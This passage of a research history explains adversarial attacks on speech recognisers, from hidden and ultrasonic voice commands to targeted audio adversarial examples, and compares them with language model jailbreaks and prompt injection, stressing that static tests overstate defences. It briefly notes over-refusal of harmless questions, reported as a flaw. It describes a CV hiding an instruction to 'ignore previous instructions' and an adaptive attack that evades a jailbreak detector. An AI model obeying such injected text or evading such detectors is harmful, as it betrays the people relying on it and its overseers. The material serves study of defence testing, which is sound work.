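# Speech recognition attacks and language model jailbreaks: which lessons about testing defences carried over

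## How speech recognisers and language models are attacked, and how a defence is tested

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded sound into text, and phones, smart speakers and cars use it to take spoken commands. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. From about 2015 to 2022, researchers learned to make sounds that speech recognisers mistranscribe or carry out as commands. They also learned, often from colleagues who worked on images, how easily a weak test makes a defence look strong. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Later work on defences against jailbreaks repeated many of the same testing errors.

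Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the field seemed to have overlooked earlier lessons about testing defences. They judged the testing of language model defences "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences ten years before. This criticism comes partly from people who had also worked on the earlier attacks, including Nicholas Carlini, who worked on hidden voice commands in 2016.

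### From sound to text

A microphone delivers sound as a list of numbers, called samples, each recording the air pressure at one instant. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues) describes four steps by which a typical recogniser turns these samples into words. The first, pre-processing, removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and drops stretches that are too quiet to be speech. This filtering is rough, so a noise with enough energy at the right frequencies gets through, whether or not a person would call it speech.

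Feature extraction then cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), set out the usual method. A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is within the frame. A filter regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing and places a tone of $f$ hertz at

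$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

A tone of 1,000 hertz maps to about 1,000 on this scale and a tone of 8,000 hertz to only about 2,840, so the scale compresses high frequencies. The method then takes logarithms, since perceived loudness also grows slowly with intensity. A final transform keeps only the components that carry most of the information.

In the prediction step, a model, nowadays a neural network, computes the probability of each possible character for every frame. A spoken word lasts for many frames, so the raw output for "lock" may be "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk". Post-processing turns such strings into words, usually by keeping several likely strings and choosing among them using a dictionary, grammar rules or the nearby words. Some newer recognisers merge feature extraction and decoding into one trained model, and *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019)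 calls these end-to-end.

Signal-processing experts usually designed the feature extraction in this pipeline by hand, and it discards parts of the sound that human listeners rely on. An attacker can therefore make speech unintelligible to people while leaving its features nearly intact. Abdullah and colleagues point out that such attacks depend little on which model processes the features. Attacks are harder when the recogniser carries information from one frame to the next, as many do, because a change at one moment can alter the transcript later on and the attacker has to adjust all moments together.

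### From prompt to refusal

A language model receives its input, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then train it on example answers and ratings of its own answers so that it follows instructions but declines some of them. Training models to refuse unsafe requests remains the most common approach to safety, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026).

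A refusal of this kind is a learned tendency, produced by the same computation as the model's other responses rather than by separate code that checks the request against a rule. The tendency can also wrongly lead a model to turn down a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes as "over-refusal".

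Developers have started to move away from training models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training that penalises unsafe content in the answer according to its severity, whereas older training taught the model to classify the request. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, did better than the earlier o3 on questions that have both innocent and harmful uses. Companies also put other software around the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defences into screening or rewriting the prompt, training the model itself, and protecting the whole system with guard models and monitoring. In the jailbreak literature, "defence" can mean any of these.

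### Adversarial examples

The attacks on both kinds of system descend from attacks on simpler ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, trace the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The modern line starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who worked on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took pictures that a network $f$ classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ to each picture $x$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$, minimising $\lVert r \rVert_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$. They found such changes for every picture they tried, and people could hardly see them. In one set of examples, the photo classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

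Szegedy and colleagues named these pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input altered to make a model give a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called the alterations "small but intentionally worst-case". Researchers are still trying to explain why they exist, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The size of an alteration is called its distortion. For sound, researchers measure it in sample values or in decibels relative to the original recording. A targeted attack has to produce one particular output, such as the transcript "call 911", while an untargeted attack can produce any error. The difference is large in speech, where an untargeted attack may cause only a misspelling.

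To find an adversarial example, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how far the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ is from the correct output $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input:

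$$x' = x + \alpha \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The plus sign pushes the output away from the correct answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and subtracts. Hugh Zhang put the symmetry plainly in 2018, in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*: training holds the data fixed and updates the model, and the attack holds the model fixed and updates the data.

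One step of this kind is often enough to fool an undefended network. Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method the standard way to test defences. It works as follows.

1. Set a limit on how far any pixel or sound sample may move from its original value, and start from a random point within the limit.
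2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to it. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If there is time, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues attacked images of handwritten digits in 40 steps, changing each pixel by up to 0.01 per step and by no more than 0.3 in total, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Even the one-step attack, with the same limit, cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

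The method suits images and sound because a pixel or audio sample can change slightly and still be valid. Text is made of discrete tokens, and none lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an attacker who computes a gradient for a prompt must still find real tokens that roughly follow it.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker knows

Whether a defence is secure depends on the attacker, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that every defence should come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, either no experiment can contradict a claim of security or any experiment can, since an attacker without limits could replace the picture with a different one. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count as breaking the defence. If a defence promises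 to resist changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative but does not break it.

In the speech work, the attacker is a stranger and the victim is the device's owner. Anyone who can get a sound to the microphone can try an attack, for example through a loudspeaker at an event or the soundtrack of an online video. The owner may well be in the room and could cancel a command on hearing it, so the sound has to pass for noise, music or a harmless remark.

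In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user. The user doesn't have to hide the attack from a listener or stay close to an original recording, and may type pages of nonsense if that works. Another survey of the same kind, *SoK* (2026), defines the attack as a transformation $T$ that turns a harmful prompt $P$, which the model would refuse, into a new prompt $T(P)$, with no limit on how much $T$ changes $P$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, often a language model, decides that the response fulfils the intent of $P$.

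In a prompt injection, the attacker writes a document, web page or email that a language model later reads for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Database engineers can stop SQL injection, an older attack, by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model takes in both as one stream of tokens.

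A hidden voice command is closer to a prompt injection than to a jailbreak in that an outsider slips an instruction into input that the victim's device would process anyway. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so rules about how quiet or small a change must be have no obvious counterpart. How hard a tester should try, however, does not depend on who the attacker is.

The terms for what an attacker knows carried over from speech recognition to language models almost unchanged. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The voice-command researchers used both terms, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) defines them for language models in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues divide the black-box case by whether the attacker sees token probabilities or only the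 finished text. A black-box attacker may also build an attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target too, a property called transferability.

Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is an old principle in cryptography, where only the key may be secret. They allow a defender some secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

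### Why a failed attack proves little

Ordinary accuracy is an average. A tester draws a few thousand typical inputs, counts the mistakes and has a good estimate. Robustness concerns the worst case, and Mądry and colleagues write the difference as a single extra operation. The average loss is $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$, and the adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

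where $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits. Nobody can try every member of $S$, so in practice the maximum is whatever the tester's search turns up.

The two quantities can differ greatly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Changes chosen to cause errors brought accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of that strength. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures, which an attacker can use a gradient to search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

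A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one shows only that one search, with one set of settings, did not find any. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, then attacked it with increasing effort under the same limit of 0.3. The same network scored 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Even the last figure is only an upper bound on its true robustness, because a better search could lower it again.

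Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. An attack can fail even when the defence is weak. The code may contain a bug, or the tester may have stopped too early or kept settings that suit a different model. Some defences make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. One simple check is to raise the permitted distortion until the attack has to succeed. Mądry and colleagues cite Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the reported accuracy reflected the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

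The most important distinction for the rest of this history is between static tests and adaptive attacks. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks designed without the defence in mind. For language models, this often means replaying published jailbreak prompts that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed to get around the specific defence being tested. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* specifies a recent one in which the attacker has the model's weights, its gradients and the deployed jailbreak detector, and rewrites the objective of a known attack so that the attack also evades the detector.

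An adaptive test can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of new defences with an adaptive test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences and got around all of them using tools that were already well known. Many of the original tests had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without accounting for what the new defence changed.

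For some networks, researchers can prove mathematically that no change to the input below a given size alters the output. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs covered only small distortions and only the particular inputs checked. Nearly all other claims that a defence is robust rest on failed attacks, so their reliability depends on how much effort went into those attacks.

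## 2015 to 2017: voice commands that people could not understand

In 2015, a phone owner's main protection against a stranger's voice commands was being able to hear them. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues at Georgetown University looked for a way around that protection in their 2015 paper, *Cocaine Noodles*. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google", the words that activate it.

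The paper first describes an attacker who controls the loudspeaker in a lift and plays what sounds like electronic noise. A passenger's phone takes the noise for a command and texts a premium-rate number that the attacker owns, or opens a web page that installs malware. The paper also describes a scenario in which a government plays such sounds to a crowd so that protesters' phones identify their owners. The black-box attack needed a sound of about 70 decibels at the phone and a victim who was not looking at the screen.

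### Removing what listeners rely on

The attack exploits feature extraction, the step that reduces each short frame of sound to a few numbers, called features. Vaidya and colleagues wrote a program, the "audio mangler", that computes the features of a spoken command and then reverses the calculation to rebuild a sound from them. Feature extraction discards much of the original sound, and the reverse calculation fills the gaps with noise. The recogniser's model receives nearly the same features as it would from the original command, but a human listener hears something close to gibberish.

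Four settings, including the length of a frame and the number of frequency bands, control how much detail survives. An attacker can find good values by trial and error, without knowing which ones the target uses. If the recogniser fails on a candidate sound, the attacker restores some detail. If the recogniser succeeds but the attacker can still hear the words clearly, the attacker removes more detail. The attacker does this before the attack, when the victim cannot notice it.

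The first test used one phone, placed 30 centimetres from a pair of speakers in a quiet room. Two authors listened to about 500 candidate sounds each and kept a total of 105, then narrowed these down with the help of listeners hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every command they finally selected worked on the phone.

When listeners typed what they heard, more than 95% transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the mangled version they wrote things like "cookie coo coo", "ok cocoa" and "People hall", and the median answer contained as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds. More people recovered the command to open Facebook than the one to open xkcd, a much less popular site, so some of them may have been guessing from a fragment. Because the team deliberately picked sounds that people found hard, the results show that such commands exist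 but give little idea of how often an attacker would succeed in a real lift.

### Two phones, a noisy room and paid listeners

Carlini, Vaidya and six others reran the attack under harder conditions in *Hidden Voice Commands*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2016. They used two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser. They played the commands from speakers about three metres away in a conference room, while recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause played from the ceiling. In the main comparison, the commands were 15 decibels louder than this background noise. Recognition failed beyond 3.5 metres or when the command was less than 5 decibels above the noise.

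Image researchers at the time usually altered the picture file itself, but these sounds had to work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. As far as the 2016 team knew, nobody had yet done the equivalent with a physical object in front of a camera.

To test whether people could understand the commands, the team recorded them beside the phones and again paid Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe them. No worker heard both the clear and the obfuscated version of a command, since hearing one would have given away the other. Workers could replay a clip as often as they liked and earned a bonus for each correct answer, which made the attack less likely to succeed than if they had heard the clip once, unexpectedly. Four authors then judged whether each transcript had the meaning of the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. They counted "activate airplane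 functionality" as understanding "turn on airplane mode", and therefore as a failed attack.

| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, obfuscated | Listeners, clear | Listeners, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Each phone figure rests on only 40 trials, so the apparent gain for "OK Google" from 90% to 95% is a difference of two trials. Each listener figure rests on 260 to 456 transcripts. The clear versions serve as a control. For "turn on airplane mode", 69% of listeners understood the clear version and 24% understood the obfuscated one. The obfuscation accounts for that fall, while the recording conditions or the listeners themselves account for the nearly one third who missed the clear version.

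The hidden command "Call 911" failed because the phones usually missed it and nearly every listener understood it. Carlini and colleagues had chosen this clip because they believed that nobody could make it out, and they wrote that "these results show we were wrong". They blamed priming, in which someone who already knows the words hears them in the noise. This happens whenever an attacker or a researcher checks a candidate clip by ear. The team concluded that they should have run several rounds with fresh listeners before settling on a clip, which a real attacker could also do.

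The team also suggested that Americans may quickly recognise such a familiar phrase. Neither explanation fully explains why the obfuscated version scored higher than the clear one, because the phrase was equally familiar in both. But without outside listeners, the team would have reported three hidden commands when they had only two.

The results also depend on how "understood" is defined. In an appendix, the team counted a listener as understanding a command if they got at least half of its speech sounds right. By that measure, 24% of listeners understood the obfuscated "OK Google" and 95% understood "call 911", both close to the main results, but the figure for airplane mode doubled to 47%.

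### A command built from the recogniser's internals

The second attack in the 2016 paper was white-box. Its target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that used an older statistical model instead of a neural network. Sphinx turns each frame $x$ of 410 samples into 13 numbers, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{MFCC}(x) = C \log\left(B \lVert Ax \rVert^2\right).$$

Here $A$ includes the Fourier transform, $B$ groups the frequencies on the mel scale, and $C$ is the final transform that keeps 13 values. To make a frame with chosen features $t$, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise $\lVert \mathrm{MFCC}(x) - t \rVert^2$. Neighbouring frames overlap, so 250 of the 410 samples are already fixed and 160 are free. With 160 free values and only 13 targets, many sounds can produce the chosen features, and most need not resemble speech.

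Running the calculation backwards in this way gave results no better than the black-box attack. The team improved the attack with two changes. They aimed for any features that Sphinx would assign to the right sequence of speech sounds, rather than copying the features of a particular recording. They also made each speech sound as short as Sphinx would accept, often four frames where a person speaking normally might take a dozen. This affects people more than Sphinx because they depend on duration, while Sphinx is fairly insensitive to it.

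The resulting files worked when the team fed them directly into Sphinx but failed when they played them aloud, because gradient descent had produced spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker to reproduce. Penalising the spikes and modelling how the equipment changed the sound both helped, but neither was enough. The team then made playback part of the search. They played each candidate frame through the loudspeaker, recorded it, measured how far its features had drifted and corrected the target, repeating this 50 times per frame. Making the command "Okay Google, take a picture" this way took 32 hours.

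Sphinx transcribed that command correctly in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away and with almost no background noise. Only one of 377 transcripts by human listeners captured the meaning of a white-box command, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. In a second test, the team placed an obfuscated phrase between two clear ones and asked people to transcribe the recording. 24% tried to write anything for the middle part, which suggests that most did not recognise it as speech.

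In their conference slides, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the white-box commands were heavily obscured but could not tolerate noise, while the black-box commands were practical but "somewhat possible to recognize". Nobody had yet demonstrated a command that was both heavily obscured and practical.

Later work weakened the claim that people could not understand the white-box commands. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, used the original code to make 54 new clips of familiar phrases. People who tried to transcribe a sample of these clips again got almost nothing right. But when people heard a clip both forwards and backwards, they picked the version that contained English 70.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 68.9% on the five original clips from 2016. Given two options, listeners also chose the correct missing last word of a phrase 67.6%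 of the time and the correct answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time.

Lepori and Firestone told their participants to expect hidden English, which a passenger in a lift would not know to do, and for the missing-word test they chose the 20 phrases that were easiest to identify. The transcription test is therefore probably closer to what a victim would experience. Even so, an owner could become suspicious without making out every word. The 2016 results support the claim that people could not transcribe the commands, but the stronger claim that the sounds meant nothing to them was wrong.

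### Three kinds of defence

Carlini and colleagues devoted much of the same paper to defences. People who have just built an attack are well placed to use it to test a proposed defence, but the team did this for only some of its defences.

The simplest defence is to notify the owner with a beep, a vibration or a light whenever the device accepts a command. The team tested whether an attacker could cancel the beep by playing its inverse. They found this nearly impossible even for an attacker who knew the tone, its timing and the position of the owner's ears, because the sound has to be cancelled at both ears and at the device's microphone. Notification can still fail if the owner is away or learns to ignore the beep.

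A stricter device could challenge the speaker to confirm each command. A fixed confirmation phrase is useless because the attacker can hide it too. A random challenge must be solvable by people but not by machines, so the team tried audio CAPTCHAs, the distorted recordings that websites used to keep out bots. They took 50 challenges from each of two popular systems, cut them into pieces and ran them through Google's speech recogniser. It solved more than half of one set perfectly and more than two-thirds of the other.

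The remaining defences try to detect or block the commands automatically. One filter deletes a small random share of the sound samples, on the theory that the machine can barely recognise an obfuscated command and will fail if the sound is damaged further. Deleting 8% of the samples cut correct transcriptions of obfuscated commands from 41.7% to 26.6% and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point. Deleting 20% cut correct transcriptions of the commands to 7.5% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by more than 14 points.

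The best-known result came from a classifier, a program that learned to tell obfuscated commands from normal speech by properties such as energy and the spread of frequencies. It caught 99.8% of the obfuscated commands, the only detection rate given in the paper's abstract, and wrongly rejected two in every 1,000 genuine ones. But the same black-box method had produced all the obfuscated commands used for training and testing. When the team tried the classifier on 51 white-box commands, it caught 69.3%. Nobody had designed those commands to escape detection, so the change of method alone let almost a third of them through.

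Carlini and colleagues never tested the classifier against an attacker who knew about it. They wrote that they had not proved their defences secure and that an attacker might be able to build commands to defeat them, but they left designing such attacks "as a future research direction". They had some grounds for optimism, because both of their attacks distorted the properties that the classifier measured, and an attacker could not predict which samples the filter would delete. But they also expected that a hidden command that kept more of the character of normal speech would probably get past the classifier. From 2017, researchers made hidden commands of roughly that kind by slightly altering ordinary recordings.

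The 99.8% is therefore the result of a static test, and the paper includes most of the information a careful reader needs to see that. It is still odd that the team assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the beep, which was never a promising defence, but tested the most promising defence only on attacks they had already made.

### Ultrasound and the microphone

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a sound too high for people to hear could reach a speech recogniser's model. Vaidya and colleagues had assumed that a hidden command must be audible, because recognisers filter out frequencies outside the range of speech.

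The attack works because a microphone is slightly non-linear, meaning that its output is not exactly proportional to its input. To a good approximation, an incoming sound $s_{\text{in}}$ produces

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\, s_{\text{in}} + B\, s_{\text{in}}^2,$$

where the second term is an unwanted side effect. The attacker takes a voice command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$:

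$$s_{\text{in}} = \left(1 + m(t)\right)\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

Everything in this signal lies above 20,000 hertz, where people hear nothing. But squaring it gives

$$s_{\text{in}}^2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + m(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2\right)\left(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\right),$$

which contains $m(t)$ on its own, at the ordinary frequencies of speech. The device's filter then removes the ultrasound as intended and leaves the voice command, with a little distortion. The filter comes too late to help, because the microphone has already recreated the voice.

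Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and an Audi's navigation system. It worked on nearly all of them. They made phones start video calls and switch to airplane mode. By then Siri responded only to its owner's "Hey Siri", so they trained it to recognise one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, of which 35 activated it.

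The range depended mostly on the hardware. Commands to Siri got through from 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s but from only 7.5 centimetres on an iPhone 5s. On an iPhone 6 Plus, the team could activate Siri from 2 centimetres but could not get a command through. Background noise also affected the success rate. On an Apple Watch, "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time against office noise, 80% of the time against café noise and 30% of the time against street noise.

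Other researchers soon extended the range. Song and Mittal at Princeton, working in parallel, reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that they could control an Android phone from three metres every time and an Amazon Echo from two metres 80% of the time. Roy and colleagues later reached 7.6 metres with an array of speakers, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). Inaudible attacks reappeared between 2024 and 2026, this time against language models that take speech as input.

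In this attack, the recogniser receives an intelligible command and transcribes it correctly, so training it on adversarial examples would not address the cause. A test that fed sound files straight into the model would not have found the problem, because the flaw is in the microphone. Zhang and colleagues proposed using microphones that do not respond to ultrasound, or adding a circuit that detects the ultrasonic signal and subtracts the voice it carries. The attack's poor range on the iPhone 6 Plus suggests that the first option is practical.

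They also proposed a software detector, since a command recovered from ultrasound differs slightly from normal speech between 500 and 1,000 hertz. To test feasibility, they recorded "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices, once normally and once through ultrasound. They trained a classifier on ten of the 24 recordings, and it correctly classified the other 14. Only seven of those 14 were attacks, and a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about once in 17 tries. The team did not try to reshape the signal to fool the detector, although they had tested the attack in five languages and at three levels of background noise.

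## 2017 to 2019: making a recording transcribe as any chosen phrase

The hidden voice commands of 2015 to 2017 were new sounds that researchers built from scratch or carried on ultrasound. Image researchers had long been able to alter an ordinary picture so that a classifier gave it whatever wrong label they wanted. The equivalent for speech is to alter a recording of one sentence so that the recogniser transcribes it as another, chosen sentence. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Houdini* and largely failed.

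### The first attempt

Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the length of the correct transcript. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and developers train on a smoother substitute. Cisse and colleagues wanted an attack that aimed at the error rate itself. Let $g(x,y)$ be the network's score for the transcript $y$ of a sound $x$, let $\hat{y}$ be the transcript it currently prefers, and let $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ be the error rate. Their loss is

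$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\left[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y).$$

The first factor changes smoothly with the sound and supplies the gradient. The second ties the loss to the number of wrong words.

This worked well for untargeted attacks. At the smallest distortion the team tried, it caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the ordinary training loss. About 100 listeners heard an original clip and its altered version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They were right 53.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

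When the team aimed for a particular transcript, the recogniser made mistakes but did not produce that transcript. In one clip a speaker says "a great saint saint Francis Xavier". The attack aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier", which sounds much like the original, and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded less like the original, the recogniser still made mistakes, but its output did not necessarily resemble the target.

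Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" on speech than on vision, where the same method, *Houdini*, had made a network find the outline of a cartoon minion in a photograph. This was a fair account of their results, but readers could mistake it for a fact about speech recognisers. Within a year, two other researchers produced every target transcription they tried, using the training loss that *Houdini* was meant to replace.

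### Scoring a transcript without knowing when each letter falls

That loss comes from connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. Graves, Fernández and colleagues introduced CTC in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006) for recordings that have transcripts but no labels showing which moment belongs to which letter.

*Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains how CTC works. For every frame of sound, the network gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to an extra symbol called the blank, or ε. An alignment is a choice of one symbol per frame. To turn an alignment into text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". Without a blank between them, the two l's of "hello" would merge into one.

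Many alignments give the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. If $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$, then the probability of a phrase $p$ is

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ gives } p} \; \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i},$$

and the CTC loss is $-\log \Pr(p \mid x)$. Suppose a sound has two frames and the target is the single letter "a". In the first frame "a" has probability 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and in the second both have 0.5. Three alignments give "a": "a a" with probability 0.3, "a ε" with 0.3 and "ε a" with 0.2. The total is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.22. Any change to the sound that makes "a" more likely in either frame lowers the loss.

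With 100 frames and 50 letters there are almost $10^{40}$ alignments, too many to list. An algorithm can still compute the sum over them quickly by merging those that have produced the same letters by the same frame. The sum contains only additions and multiplications, so it has a gradient. An attacker can therefore measure how far a sound is from any chosen sentence, and find which way to move each sample to get closer, without deciding in advance when each letter should fall.

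### The attack

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser trained with CTC. Both had worked on the hidden voice commands of 2016. Their white-box attack feeds the altered file directly into the model, with no loudspeaker or microphone. An attack counts as a success only if the output matches the target character for character.

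They measure distortion by comparing the largest sample of the change $\delta$ with the largest sample of the recording $x$:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the change peaks at 100, the distortion is $20\log_{10}(100/10{,}000) = -40$ dB. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, and a more negative number means a quieter change.

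Ideally the attacker would minimise this distortion on the condition that the transcript is the target $t$. Gradient descent copes badly with such a condition, so Carlini and Wagner move it into the sum that they minimise, as image researchers had done before them:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

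The first term keeps the change small, $\ell$ is the CTC loss for the target, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The change's peak has a separate limit, $\tau$, because a search that minimises the peak directly tends to oscillate around a solution without settling. The attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a generous limit $\tau$.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole sum with respect to every sample, going back through the network and the feature extraction, and adjust all the samples together.
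3. When the recogniser outputs the target, save the result, lower $\tau$ and continue from there.
4. When no solution turns up under the lower limit, stop and keep the last success.

The search may take up to 5,000 steps. The 2016 team had built their white-box commands one frame at a time.

Little of this was new apart from the loss. In the slides for their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner called the CTC loss "the only necessary change" to the method for images, but the next slide described, in ever smaller print, the tuning that the attack had also needed. They wanted to know which properties of adversarial examples are specific to images and which are general, and found that most results for images held for audio too.

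The main test used the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, a Mozilla collection of recorded sentences, with ten wrong transcripts chosen at random as targets for each clip. Every attack succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB relative to the original clip. Making one altered clip took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per clip when ten were made at once.

The paper's abstract describes the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. At the average distortion of −31 dB, the change peaks at about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude, or about 0.08% of its peak power, so the description fits the average case if similarity is measured by power. But the distortions ranged from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the change peaks at 18% of the recording's peak amplitude. Carlini and Wagner did not report a listening test, but they invited readers to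 play the clips and judge for themselves.

The CTC loss also leads an attacker to make some unnecessary changes to the audio. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss still makes the "A" more like an "A", although only the last letter needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took a finished example, fixed its alignment and continued with a loss that falls to zero for each frame once the wanted symbol is the most likely one. They also weighted each frame separately, because some characters are harder to produce than others. These changes reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB. The quieter examples worked reliably only against a simple decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With a decoder that considers several alignments, the transcription was often close to the target but not exact.

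DeepSpeech outputs one symbol for each of 50 frames per second, so it can produce at most 50 characters per second. The attack reached this limit with a mean distortion of −18 dB. In their talk, the pair used a clip that DeepSpeech had transcribed as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table". After the attack, DeepSpeech transcribed it as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, as far as "the epoch of incredulity".

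The attack could make clips of classical music transcribe as speech with distortion of −20 dB, although this took 20,000 steps. Making speech transcribe as nothing was easiest, requiring distortion of less than −45 dB. This partly explains why longer recordings made better starting points. They contain more sounds, and the attacker can silence the unwanted ones instead of creating new ones.

A single step along the gradient, often enough to fool an image network, never produced a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off far from the target. Houdini's targeted attack, like Carlini and Wagner's, took repeated steps, so the number of steps cannot fully explain its failure. It may have stopped too early, allowed too little distortion or used a loss poorly suited to targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner did not rerun it to find out. Whatever the cause, the adversarial examples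 existed and Houdini's search failed to find them.

### Why the altered recordings failed through the air

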